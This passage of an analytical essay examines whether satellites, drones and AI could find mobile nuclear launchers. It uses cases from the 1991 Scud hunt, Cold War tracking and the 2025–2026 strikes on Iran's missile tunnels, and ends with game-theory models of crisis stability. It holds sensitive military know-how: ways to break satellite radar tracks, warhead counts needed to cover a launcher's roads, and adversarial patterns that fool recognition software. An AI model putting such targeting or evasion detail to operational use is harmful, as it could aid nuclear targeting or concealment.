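But the percentages measure how much of the road network is visible, and a disarming strike has to find the launchers. Even on a visible road, the software may fail to pick out a single launcher in traffic. Launchers are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the network, because crews who know which roads are hidden will prefer them. Lieber and Press reply that this pushes the launchers into a smaller area, where the attacker can concentrate its drones and ground sensors. Their reply is strong if the drones can operate there safely, but weak if the hidden roads lead to tunnels.

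Launchers can also move or fire between satellite passes. In a 24-minute gap, a launcher can drive 16 kilometres, and General Selva estimated that a North Korean crew needs only half that time to fire. Lieber and Press accept that crews could dash from one shelter to another between passes, but they would need to know the orbits precisely and would have little margin for error. Drones could fill the gap if they survived North Korea's air defences, which seems more likely in a war that has already damaged those defences than on the first day of a surprise attack.

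### Following a launcher across China

China is about 80 times as large as North Korea, and drones outside its borders could observe only the edges. An attacker would have to rely more on satellites. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined whether 21 radar satellites, a system that the United States planned at the time and later dropped, could follow a DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile small enough to travel on ordinary roads. Each satellite would have had about 13 minutes before a handover. Li found several ways to break the track:

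- **Obstacles.** If a launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, they block the radar whenever the satellite is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The moving-target radar also fails when the satellite is more than 70 degrees up. The launcher is then visible for less than a quarter of the satellite's path, measured by angle. On a road lined with trees, it may hardly be visible at all.
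- **Direction.** The radar measures only motion towards or away from it. A launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour at right angles to the beam can vanish for 36 to 100 seconds. It also vanishes briefly at almost every turn, and at a busy junction the radar may be unable to tell which vehicle it was following.
- **Shape.** A box with flat, slightly tilted sides would deflect most of the radar beam away from the satellite. If the box made the launcher's echo fifty times weaker, the United States would need about 200 satellites instead of 21.

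Li concluded that the system could not follow launchers continuously if China took such simple precautions. In Li's analysis, the launchers survive only because the attacker loses sight of them, since mobility alone would not protect them. If the United States knew where a launcher was, 2 to 16 warheads of 100 kilotons each would cover every stretch of ordinary road the launcher could reach before a submarine's missile arrived. Twenty launchers would require at most 320 warheads, and the United States had more than 1,600 of that type.

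Part of this argument is out of date. Launching 200 radar satellites seemed absurd in 2007, but by April 2024 SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communications satellites in orbit. A rich country could now launch hundreds of small radars, although Li's figure of 200 assumed much more powerful ones. Trees and hills still block radar, but they are less likely to hide the launcher from every satellite at once when more satellites are viewing from more directions.

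Li also considered space radar almost entirely on its own. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, doubts that any single technology will solve the problem and expects progress to come from combining many. Drones, tracked phones, security cameras, hacked computers and informants would each detect the target occasionally, and AI would combine these detections and decide where to aim the next sensor. If five such sources each had an independent 40 percent chance of locating a launcher in a given hour, at least one would succeed 92 percent of the time. If all five worked only when the crew left a particular valley, the chance would be much closer to 40 percent.

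Bracken borrows this way of thinking from business, where Uber combined digital maps, mobile phones and online payment into one service. The comparison supports the idea that ordinary technologies can become powerful when combined. But Uber's drivers want the company to know where they are, while a missile crew can leave its phones at home and its commanders can change any habit they suspect a rival has noticed.

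### Does AI help the hider as well?

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI can also help the side that is hiding. Press says it is an open question whether AI can deceive sensors as well as it can interpret their data, but adds that even sceptics concede that operators of nuclear forces will become less confident that those forces can survive.

A hider can deceive a recognition program by exploiting how it learns. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify what is in it. Fetter and Sankaran explain that a change that fools one network often fools others, even ones of a different design. A hider could therefore build its own recognition program, find patterns that defeat it, and paint them on launchers without access to the attacker's program. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such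 tricks.

Most of this work used digital images. A painted pattern has to work from many angles and under mud, and it does not affect radar. Researchers have altered real stop signs to fool self-driving cars, so physical tricks are possible, but disguising a stop sign is much simpler than disguising an 18-metre vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

AI could also help hiders in simpler ways. Software could use satellite orbits, weather forecasts and maps of tree cover to choose when and where to move a launcher. It could also generate false radio traffic for hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters.

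Lieber and Press still expect the hunters to have the advantage. The hunters are usually richer, and the hider has to defeat every sensor it knows about as well as some it doesn't. Its precautions may also create new weaknesses. For example, extra guards around a shelter can make the shelter easier to find by satellite.

The hider, however, needs only a few launchers to survive on the day of an attack. The attacker's programs have to find every launcher at the first attempt, possibly despite new kinds of disguise. The attacker will probably still have considerable doubt, even if its average results improve greatly. That doubt gives the hider little comfort, because the hider can't test its disguises against the attacker's real programs.

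### Why tunnels are a separate problem

Satellites can monitor a tunnel's entrances and traffic, but they can gather only indirect evidence of what is inside. Interferometry, which compares radar images of the same place taken at different times, can detect slight ground movements and help reveal underground construction. Spectroscopy can identify vapours leaking from a facility. These methods may show that a tunnel exists or that people are working in it, but not how many launchers it holds.

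An attacker could try to track how many launchers are in a tunnel by counting them in and out. Suppose its sensors record 95 percent of movements. After 100 movements, they will have missed about five. Missed entries and exits partly cancel, so the total is typically wrong by about two launchers, but the attacker can't tell whether it is too high or too low. The attacker also needs a correct starting figure. If the tunnel has an exit the attacker hasn't found, the count may be worthless.

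Machine learning makes this surveillance much cheaper, because a program can monitor hundreds of entrances day and night. It can also detect unusual traffic, such as a line of support vehicles that suggests the crews are about to leave. A missile kept deep in a tunnel usually has to come out to be fired, so a known entrance is a good place to wait for it. An attacker willing to strike every entrance has to know where all of them are, even though it doesn't need to know what is inside.

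### What is public about current programmes

The best-known American project is Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. In 2018 Reuters revealed a secret Pentagon research effort to use AI to anticipate missile launches by North Korea and other countries and to track the launchers. The report was early evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a system, but it didn't show that the Pentagon had one that worked. The American military has also tested AI that looks for signs of an invasion, such as troops gathering near a border, though thousands of troops are far easier to find than one truck under a net.

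In late 2024 Fetter and Sankaran reported that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency had begun to build large constellations of small satellites. China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as it expanded their use for military surveillance and targeting. These programmes mainly support conventional forces, but the same satellites can pass over nuclear bases. Fetter and Sankaran still treated continuous radar coverage of the earth as a future capability, which hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide.

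China has also placed a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, in an orbit high enough to keep one large region in view. Small Wars Journal (2025) puts its resolution at about 20 metres. Li estimated that a DF-31 launcher is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so it would fill less than one pixel. The radar could help China find an aircraft carrier but could not tell a launcher from a lorry. This fits Bracken's view that China's search for moving targets concentrates on ships and aircraft.

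Scholars disagree about whether small satellites, machine learning and other new technologies will let major powers undermine each other's ability to retaliate. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on this question.

The missing evidence is mostly secret. Bracken notes that every country involved closely guards its plans for hunting mobile missiles. Outsiders don't know how well American military satellites detect moving vehicles, how often the recognition programs mistake a lorry for a launcher, or how those programs perform against real launchers whose crews are trying to hide. They also don't know whether spying or hacking has already revealed the shelters' locations.

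Published estimates could therefore be much too low, as they were for much of the Cold War, when few outsiders knew how closely the American navy was tracking Soviet missile submarines. They could also be too high, because a government that wants to worry its rivals has as much reason to hide a failing program as a working one.

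## What have real hunts for hidden missiles shown?

Much more is publicly known about hunts for conventional missiles, which governments have carried out in open war. American and allied aircraft spent about six weeks in 1991 looking for Iraqi launchers. Israel has attacked Iranian launchers since June 2025, and the United States joined in on a large scale in 2026. The attackers did not have to destroy every launcher at once in any of these wars.

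### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia from trucks in the desert. The missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, but U.S. officials feared that they would draw Israel into the war and split the U.S. alliance with Arab states. Satellites detected the heat of each launch, aircraft patrolled the launch areas, and special forces searched on the ground. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) quotes Acton as reporting that about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers did not result in the confirmed destruction of a single mobile launcher.

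The aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. After the war, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study, concluded that most of these were decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked the same on infrared and radar sensors. Patrolling crews sighted a real launcher 42 times but could aim well enough to release a weapon only eight times.

There is no confirmed case of a bomb destroying one of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Bombs may have wrecked some without leaving proof, but Iraq was still firing Scuds in the last week of the war.

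Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a poor guide to a nuclear case. Their best argument is that the United States had hardly prepared for the hunt. When the war began on 17 January, American intelligence had not identified the surveyed launch sites or the hiding places. A country planning a disarming strike would have spent years mapping both.

They also note that Iraqi crews received their orders by land line and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. They doubt that a nuclear-armed state would accept such slow communications, which an attacker could also cut. This doubt is less convincing, because China's older practice of delayed retaliation left plenty of time for slow orders, and a government that feared discovery might well accept them.

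The aircraft hunting Scuds in 1991 carried conventional bombs, whereas a nuclear warhead can wreck an unprotected launcher kilometres from the blast. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, so its launcher is easier to hide and can use more roads. North Korea's short-range missiles, some of which are still Scuds, benefit more from this than China's largest missiles do.

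Finally, the pilots took few risks. The survey noted Israeli complaints that the patrols were "less than aggressive". An air force hunting nuclear missiles aimed at its own cities would presumably accept heavier losses.

The 2006 war in Lebanon fits the argument about preparation. Israel destroyed most of Hezbollah's longest-range rockets on the first day, which suggests that it already knew where they were. Israel failed to stop the much smaller rockets, and people often cite the war as another failed hunt.

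### What could American intelligence track in the Cold War?

Long and Green argue more broadly that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles better than outside experts believed. Their evidence is much stronger for submarines.

The US Navy laid microphones on the seabed to exploit an ocean layer where sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones could not pinpoint a submarine, but they narrowed the area that American submarines and patrol aircraft had to search. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within range of the United States. An American submarine could wait there, detect one and sometimes follow it for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were trailing.

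The hunt became harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed submarines with longer-range missiles. These submarines could stay close to home, where the Soviet fleet protected them and the water was too shallow for the long-range microphones to work well. American submarines could still follow them by waiting near their ports. The American navy also used signals intelligence, reportedly including taps on Soviet undersea cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

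Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify each Soviet submarine and knew which were in port and which were at sea. He felt able to do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice. He was describing his own service's success, but the collisions and the spending on new sensors support his account, as does Soviet behaviour. Moscow had a spy ring inside the US Navy and seems to have taken the threat seriously.

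The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985, and in July of that year President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles vulnerable to American strategic forces. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. If a country had a hundred launchers, an attack that just met this goal would leave 25 to 50 of them. Destroying that share might have been useful in a war between countries with thousands of warheads, but it falls far short of a disarming strike.

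The main method was intercepting radio messages. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, any of which might transmit. Satellites alone could only narrow a transmitter's location to an area several kilometres across. Analysts could locate the launcher precisely if they could also decode the messages and knew which field site each code name stood for.

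How often this worked is still secret. The agency's history has two pages on its work against mobile missiles, but censors removed both. A Russian officer wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of the SS-24, a missile carried on trains, but this account adds little because it cites Western press reports as its source. The historian Matthew Aid also reports intercepts from the SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. Intercepting a missile unit's signals does not necessarily reveal where all its launchers are.

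The United States also worked on a stealthy drone that would circle over the Soviet Union and follow launchers continuously. It was enormously expensive, and the government cancelled it after the Cold War without fielding it. Washington would have had less reason to pay for the drone if radio intercepts had already let it track the launchers well.

Long and Green argue that outside experts were too sure an American first strike would fail, though they don't claim it would have worked. They cite an earlier mistake of the same kind. In the 1950s most analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force, thought the United States could not find Soviet air bases. By then American officials had already located many of them by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. This precedent is weaker evidence about mobile missiles, because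 air bases don't move.

### The silo fields of 2021

In the summer of 2021, civilian analysts found three fields of missile silos in the deserts of northern China, with room for roughly 300 missiles. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute, found the first near Yumen in Planet's satellite images. Korda and Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, found a second near Hami a few weeks later. A US Air Force research institute reported the third, near Ordos, in August.

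Builders had covered the silo holes with dome-shaped shelters, which hid the work inside but helped the analysts recognise the site. China had used similar shelters at a missile training site near Jilantai, where analysts already knew it was building silos. At Yumen the shelters stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid, with new roads and cable trenches between them, so an analyst who found a few could follow the grid to the rest.

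Construction had been under way for about 15 months at Yumen and nearly five months at Hami when news of each site broke. American intelligence had probably noticed sooner. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said the public had found what the command had been warning about all along.

These discoveries are weak evidence of how well anyone could find mobile launchers. The analysts had months to look for silos, which stay in place for decades, whereas a picture of a moving launcher is out of date within minutes. They could also miss a few silos and correct the count later.

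### Iran, June 2025

Iran's missile force combines fixed and moving targets. Iran keeps most of its launchers in tunnel bases, which Iranian officials call missile cities, and drives them out to fire. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War Part II* (2025), an analysis on a military blog, judges that Israel effectively can't destroy the tunnels. But the tunnels also leave the force less ready. If the launchers don't disperse before an attack, aircraft can block the entrances or hit the launchers as they emerge.

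Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Within a few days the Israeli air force claimed to control the skies and to have destroyed 120 launchers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), Iran had no air defences left to cover the launchers as they came out of their tunnels. Israeli aircraft struck the vehicles and the tunnel entrances, trapping the remaining missiles inside.

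Iran soon fired fewer missiles. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) cites an Israeli military correspondent who said that barrages had shrunk from about 40 missiles to a handful. *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (Cicurel, 2025) dates the steep decline to after 17 June.

The number of launchers destroyed is less certain. According to The Jerusalem Post, some senior Israeli officers put it at half of Iran's total and others at two-thirds. These were the attacker's own figures, and the drop in fire can't confirm them because Iran could have been saving its missiles. The Israeli military rejected that explanation and said Iran was struggling to coordinate large attacks. If so, some of the launchers that stopped firing may have been intact but cut off from orders.

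Israel also didn't strike as hard as it could have at the start. Binnie (2025) noted in *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* that Israel didn't attack some known missile bases within range and spent effort on less urgent targets. The campaign therefore doesn't show how many launchers an all-out opening strike could have hit.

### Iran, 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was a bigger test. To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* describes the first week. The attackers had spent years locating the tunnel bases, whose roads, entrances and surface buildings satellites can photograph. Slow surveillance aircraft circled over some of the bases, and jets or armed drones attacked when activity was spotted. Heavy bombers struck the entrances, partly because the United States had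 too few bombs that could reach the tunnels.

Commercial satellite images confirm some of the results. Near Shiraz, several launchers moved from a tunnel to a nearby canyon, where aircraft destroyed them before they could fire. An image from 1 March shows an undamaged launcher on a road near Isfahan, beside a fresh crater apparently left by a bomb that missed it.

US Central Command said Iranian launches fell by 86 percent in four days. But by then Iran had fired more than 500 missiles, and launches never fell to zero. Fire on Israel dropped from about 100 missiles a day to about 20, and then to four or five on some days. Launches at targets in the Gulf held steady at about 21 a day over three days, according to Bloomberg data reported by The Express Tribune (2026). Iran had given local commanders authority to fire, and it kept firing after the attackers killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

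After five weeks, the United States and Israel disagreed about how many of Iran's missile launchers were left. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report an American estimate that about half were intact. Israeli officials said only 20 to 25 percent were operational. The Pentagon called the American figure, which came from anonymous sources, "completely wrong".

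Much of the gap comes from launchers trapped underground, which the American estimate may count as intact and the Israeli one leaves out. This Is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact* reports a separate Israeli estimate that, of about 470 launchers, strikes had destroyed about 200 and put another 80 out of action by hitting tunnel entrances and other underground facilities. Iran still had 57 percent of its launchers if those 80 count as survivors, which is close to the American estimate, and 40 percent if they count as losses. Israeli estimates also differed from one another, since even 40 percent is well above the 20 to 25 percent in the first one.

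The Pentagon emphasized the drop in missile fire, which it put at 90 percent by 19 March. If half the launchers were intact, they were firing on average at about a fifth of their opening rate. The attackers had suppressed more launchers than they had destroyed.

The attackers also had trouble finding the launchers that escaped. Two anonymous officials told Britzky and colleagues that Iranian crews had managed to fire and then move, which made their launchers hard to track. The United States had had the same problem with the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Two anonymous officials are limited evidence, but they were describing a 2026 campaign in which the attackers had some of the world's best sensors and aircraft overhead. Their account is therefore some of the best public evidence on how hard it still is to find a moving launcher.

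The missiles were even harder to count. *US can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported in late March that the status of another third was unclear. Bombs had probably damaged, destroyed or buried those missiles, but American intelligence could not tell which.

### How long did the tunnels stay shut?

Blocking an entrance often gained the attackers very little time. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, citing The New York Times, reports American assessments that Iranian crews had dug out bombed bunkers and silos and returned them to service within hours. They did so even though American and Israeli aircraft also bombed their bulldozers.

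The work, done with ordinary bulldozers and dump trucks, sped up after a ceasefire in April. By the end of May, according to a CNN analysis of satellite images reported by GDN Online, Iran had reopened 50 of the 69 tunnel entrances that the attackers had struck at 18 bases and filled nearly all the craters in the roads. At Dezful, four of five entrances were open by 12 May, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026).

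The strikes probably did little harm deep underground, although an open entrance doesn't prove that the launchers inside still work. An American military official quoted by Ynet said many missiles were in caves cut into granite, so the United States often collapsed the ground around a site without destroying it. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran’s Missiles Aren’t Gone* (2026) cites American assessments that Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz by mid-May.

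Sampson's *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (2026) reported that the United States struck Iranian missile sites again on 26 June. In July, satellite images in The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) suggested that Iran had quickly repaired underground bases. Onalert's *Ιράν* (2026) describes more construction at missile sites in early November. American forces hit a launch site on Qeshm Island that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US strikes Iranian IRGC missile launch site on Qeshm Island*.

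By then American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Officials had low confidence in the figure because the missiles were so hard to track. Some of the missiles may have been new. *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Iran was rebuilding its factories and that Russia was reportedly sending more missiles, though the White House disputed the findings.

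### Would a nuclear attack do better?

The campaigns against Iran's missiles succeeded by the standards of conventional war. Fewer missiles came each day, and interceptors stopped many of those that did. A disarming strike on a nuclear power must meet a much higher standard. Iran fired more than 500 missiles in the first days of the 2026 war. If they had carried nuclear warheads and defences had stopped 99 percent of them, at least five would still have exploded.

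The attackers also disabled far too small a share of launchers to be likely to eliminate a whole force. If an attacker had an independent 80 percent chance of disabling each of twenty launchers, matching the most favourable Israeli figure from 2026, its chance of disabling all twenty would be about 1 percent. At 60 percent, the figure in the Israeli breakdown, it would be about 1 in 27,000. The attackers needed weeks of bombing to reach even these rates.

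But a nuclear attacker would have advantages that Israel and the United States gave up by using conventional weapons. It could strike every known base within minutes, whereas one researcher quoted by To Vima said the conventional strikes came in waves that destroyed two or three targets at a time. It wouldn't need to control the air first. Nuclear explosions could bury the entrances much deeper, and fallout would make it dangerous to send in bulldozers. Iran's quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that a state with ten long-range missiles behind a few known tunnel entrances could dig them out after a nuclear attack.

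Delaying a launch also helps the attacker less in a nuclear war. In a conventional war, a launcher stuck underground for a week can't take part in that week's fighting, so blocking its tunnel is nearly as good as destroying the launcher. But a nuclear missile that crews dig out after a week can still destroy a city, so the attacker would have to find and watch every entrance until the war ended. The strikes on Iranian bulldozers suggest that an attacker that controlled the air might manage this for some time.

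Few nuclear powers would lose control of their skies as quickly as Iran did. Long and Green suggest that stealthy drones could avoid the strongest Chinese air defences by entering from the west, but it is hard to imagine slow aircraft circling openly over Chinese bases. North Korea's defences are weaker, and its territory is less than a tenth the size of Iran's, so the Iranian campaigns are a better guide to a war there than to one with China. But North Korea could still fire while an attacker was suppressing its defences.

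The most useful finding for a weaker nuclear power may be how little the attackers knew afterwards about what they had destroyed. In Iraq, pilots claimed to have destroyed about 80 launchers, but investigators could confirm none. In Iran, after a month of bombing, American intelligence was sure of the fate of only a third of the missiles. A leader would need to be much surer than that before ordering a disarming strike.

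## What happens in a crisis when only one side can see?

In peacetime, a leader who can't be sure of destroying every enemy launcher can easily choose not to attack. In a crisis, holding back looks worse because the other side might fire first. If the stronger side can find most of the weaker side's launchers, and the weaker side knows or suspects this, both may feel they have little time to act.

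### Why waiting starts to look dangerous

Suppose a weaker state has twenty mobile launchers, each with one missile, and most are in their garrisons when the crisis begins. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but ordinary precautions could push them towards one:

1. The stronger side can see the launchers and could destroy nearly all of them, but only until they scatter.
2. The weaker side knows its garrisons are exposed, so it sends the launchers out to hide. A crew driving out to hide looks much like a crew driving out to fire.
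3. The stronger side moves submarines, aircraft and drones closer so that it can hit any launcher that prepares to fire. A disarming strike would need the same forces in the same places.
4. The weaker side sees these forces arrive and concludes that an attack is near. It may consider using a few weapons while it still has them.

A RAND estimate cited by Glaser and Fetter projected that in 2017 an American attack would leave China with 15 to 27 warheads if its forces were at low alert, and 41 to 72 if they were at high alert. China would therefore have a strong reason to put its forces on alert and disperse them early in a crisis, and any American official who favoured a strike would want it carried out before then.

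Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, explain why the attacker has to get close. In a RAND model, covering one moving launcher took three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads from a submarine's missile with a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. From very close range, even conventional weapons might work, which would make the threat more believable. But the chance to strike would last only minutes, so the attacker would feel pressure to take it.

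Better sensors also lower the probability of attack at which striking first looks better than waiting. Suppose the stronger side expects one of the twenty missiles to survive its strike and destroy a city. If it waits, there is some chance, q, that the weaker side fires all twenty. If the stronger side counts only its own cities, it loses one by striking and an average of 20q by waiting, so striking looks better once q exceeds 5 percent. If the launchers were well hidden and twelve missiles would survive, q would have to exceed 60 percent. This calculation is crude because it ignores the people the strike would kill and the reaction of other nuclear powers. A leader who took these into account would need to believe q was much higher before striking.

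The weaker side can make the same calculation. Its fear of an attack makes it more likely to fire, which raises q again. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces the idea of fear as a motive for war to the Greek historian Thucydides, who listed it alongside greed and honour, and to Thomas Hobbes, who developed the analysis.

The weaker side's fear of losing its weapons is a poor reason to use them all, because launching everything at a country with thousands of warheads would be suicidal. Glaser and Fetter worry more about a limited attack. If China planned to use a few nuclear weapons to make the United States back down over Taiwan, it might feel it had to do so before an American strike made that impossible.

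Brendan Green and Austin Long reply that this argument contradicts Glaser and Fetter's view that the threat of limited American retaliation would deter China from a limited attack (Green, Long and colleagues 2017). If that threat would deter China, its vulnerability shouldn't drive it to attack. The objection is sound as long as Chinese leaders believe that restraint will keep them safe, but weaker if they think the United States will attack whatever they do.

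Dispersing launchers may not calm a crisis for long either. Green and Long point out that a launcher and its support vehicles have to coordinate fuel, halts and rest, so radio silence gets harder to keep as days pass. Jamming a radar satellite would blind it, but would also show the attacker which area is worth searching. Green and Long expect whichever side strikes first in the contest between sensors and jammers to have an advantage. The weaker side might therefore want to attack satellites early, and the stronger side could easily take this for the start of a nuclear attack.

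### What each side believes

The danger depends on what each side believes as well as on what the sensors can do. Four situations matter most:

| Situation | Can the stronger side find every launcher? | Does the stronger side think it can? | Does the weaker side think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret transparency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feared transparency | No | No | Yes |
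| False confidence | No | Yes | Either |

A weaker state that knows its weapons can be found and destroyed may give way in a crisis because it has no means of retaliating. If it only fears that they can be, it still behaves as if they were exposed, even though the stronger side knows that it couldn't destroy them all. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can destabilise a crisis merely by seeming to work. Glaser and Fetter make the same point about China, and add that American programmes to limit damage encourage the American and Chinese governments to overrate what such programmes can do, whether or not they succeed.

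Geist and Lohn base much of their argument on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, who disagreed about whether AI could track launchers at all. The workshops provide informed opinion, but Russian behaviour gives the argument some support. In November 2015 Russian television showed a slide of a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliating against an opponent with better missile defences and targeting, although many Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

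Geist and Lohn say that a tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works. This makes sense if both sides can act. A weaker side that is sure to lose every weapon has nothing left to threaten with, and one whose weapons are plainly safe can wait. When the system nearly works, the weaker side has weapons it fears losing, and the stronger side can hope to destroy almost all of them.

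The workshop participants expected the worst risks just after a new capability appeared, before anyone understood its limits. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps makes the related argument that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. AGI usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most kinds of valuable work. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes companies and governments careless. A fast race would also leave a weaker nuclear power less time to protect its weapons.

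False confidence could lead directly to a failed strike. Suppose a country has twenty launchers but its rival's analysts think it has eighteen. The rival's sensors find all eighteen known launchers, just as they would if the analysts were right. So if there was a 30 percent chance before the search that the country had two more launchers somewhere nobody was watching, the chance is still 30 percent afterward.

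Testing can remove only part of this doubt. If a system found every launcher in 100 realistic exercises, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 exercises without a miss. Even then, the exercises would test the system only against hiding methods the testers had thought of. The US Air Force's experimental recognition program failed in this way when it was given unfamiliar images.

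### Why a secret advantage is hard to use

A state that can find its rival's launchers has to decide whether to let the rival know. According to Green and Long in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), revealing the ability lets the rival take countermeasures, but keeping it secret means the rival doesn't know how weak its position is and has no reason to give way. Their essay *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine built to deter any attack deters nobody because Moscow hasn't announced it yet.

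The dilemma is especially severe for sensors. A bare claim to have found the launchers proves little, since a government that had failed to find them could claim the same. It would need to show evidence, such as a recent photograph of a hidden launcher. But the crew could learn from the photograph which hiding place had failed, and perhaps what kind of sensor had found it, and move within the hour.

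Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, presumably because losing it then matters less. They are also more likely to do so if they doubt that the rival can respond. A tapped phone line or an informant is hard to duplicate and easy for a rival to counter once revealed, so a government would want to keep it secret. It would have less reason to hide a network of hundreds of radar satellites, because rivals can see the satellites in orbit anyway and a poor country would struggle to stop them all from working.

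Secrecy can also make a crisis worse. A weaker side that wrongly believes its launchers are safe may refuse to back down. The stronger side, which alone knows they are exposed, may also refuse, with each expecting the other to yield. A leak can instead frighten a rival that the secret's owner never meant to threaten, as leaks from Moscow's spies inside the US Navy may have done during the Cold War.

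Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* compares a secret build-up with a public one. A secret capability gives the rival less chance to prepare, but its owner gains nothing without attacking, and a spy could expose the plan. A public capability might make the rival surrender without a war, but it also gives the rival time to find countermeasures. This is the same dilemma on a larger scale, so the most reliable ways to attack are the least useful for making threats.

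### When doubt deters and when it invites attack

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use game theory to work out when doubt about weapons protects a small power. In their model, a big power has to decide whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. The chance that the small power has them is m. Only the big power knows how much it would gain from attacking, a. If the small power is armed, the big power loses an extra amount, c, by attacking it. The big power loses d if it leaves an armed small power alone, because the small power might pass the weapons to terrorists or misuse them in some other way.

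On average, attacking is worth a − mc to the big power, and holding back is worth −md. The big power therefore attacks if

a > m(c − d).

Suppose c is 100 and d is 20. If the big power knows that the small one is unarmed, it attacks for any gain above zero. If it knows that the small one is armed, it attacks only for a gain above 80. If it thinks the small one is equally likely to be armed or unarmed, it attacks only for a gain above 40.

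Doubt thus protects an unarmed small power, because a big power that would gain 30 by attacking will hold back in case the small power has weapons. But doubt can also endanger an armed small power, because a big power that would gain 60 will attack, although it would have held back if it had known about the weapons.

Weapons give the big power more reason to attack if it thinks the small power's leaders are so reckless that d exceeds c. An armed state may therefore keep quiet about its weapons for fear of looking reckless. Baliga and Sjöström mention Saddam Hussein, who had no such weapons by the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The doubt did not prevent the United States from invading Iraq in 2003.

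The model also suggests that removing doubt can be a mistake for the big power. In the cases that Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on, a small power that can't hide its lack of weapons always tries to acquire some, while one that can rely on doubt for protection may not.

A country has a harder choice when one rival would attack it for being weak and another would attack to stop it becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this situation. In the model, whether the country should stay ambiguous about its strength depends partly on how accurate its rivals' intelligence is.

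The doubt in Baliga and Sjöström's model is about whether weapons exist. North Korea and Pakistan have tested theirs, so what protects them is doubt about whether an attacker could destroy every weapon. The model needs only a small change to cover this. Let s be the chance that at least one weapon would survive and hit the attacker. Attacking is then worth a − sc, holding back is worth −d, and the big power attacks if

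a > sc − d.

With twenty launchers and a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, s is 64 percent if no defence stops the survivors. With c at 100 and d at 20, the threshold is 44, so the big power attacks only if it expects to gain more than that from the war. If better sensors cut s to 10 percent, the threshold falls to −10, and even a big power that expected to gain nothing from the war would attack to remove the danger.

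A crisis can have the same effect without any change in the sensors. If the stronger power becomes convinced that the weaker one is about to fire, d rises. When d is 70, the threshold is −6, even though s is still 64 percent. First-strike uncertainty therefore deters best when the stronger power has little to fear from leaving the weaker one's weapons alone.

### Does superiority give leverage?

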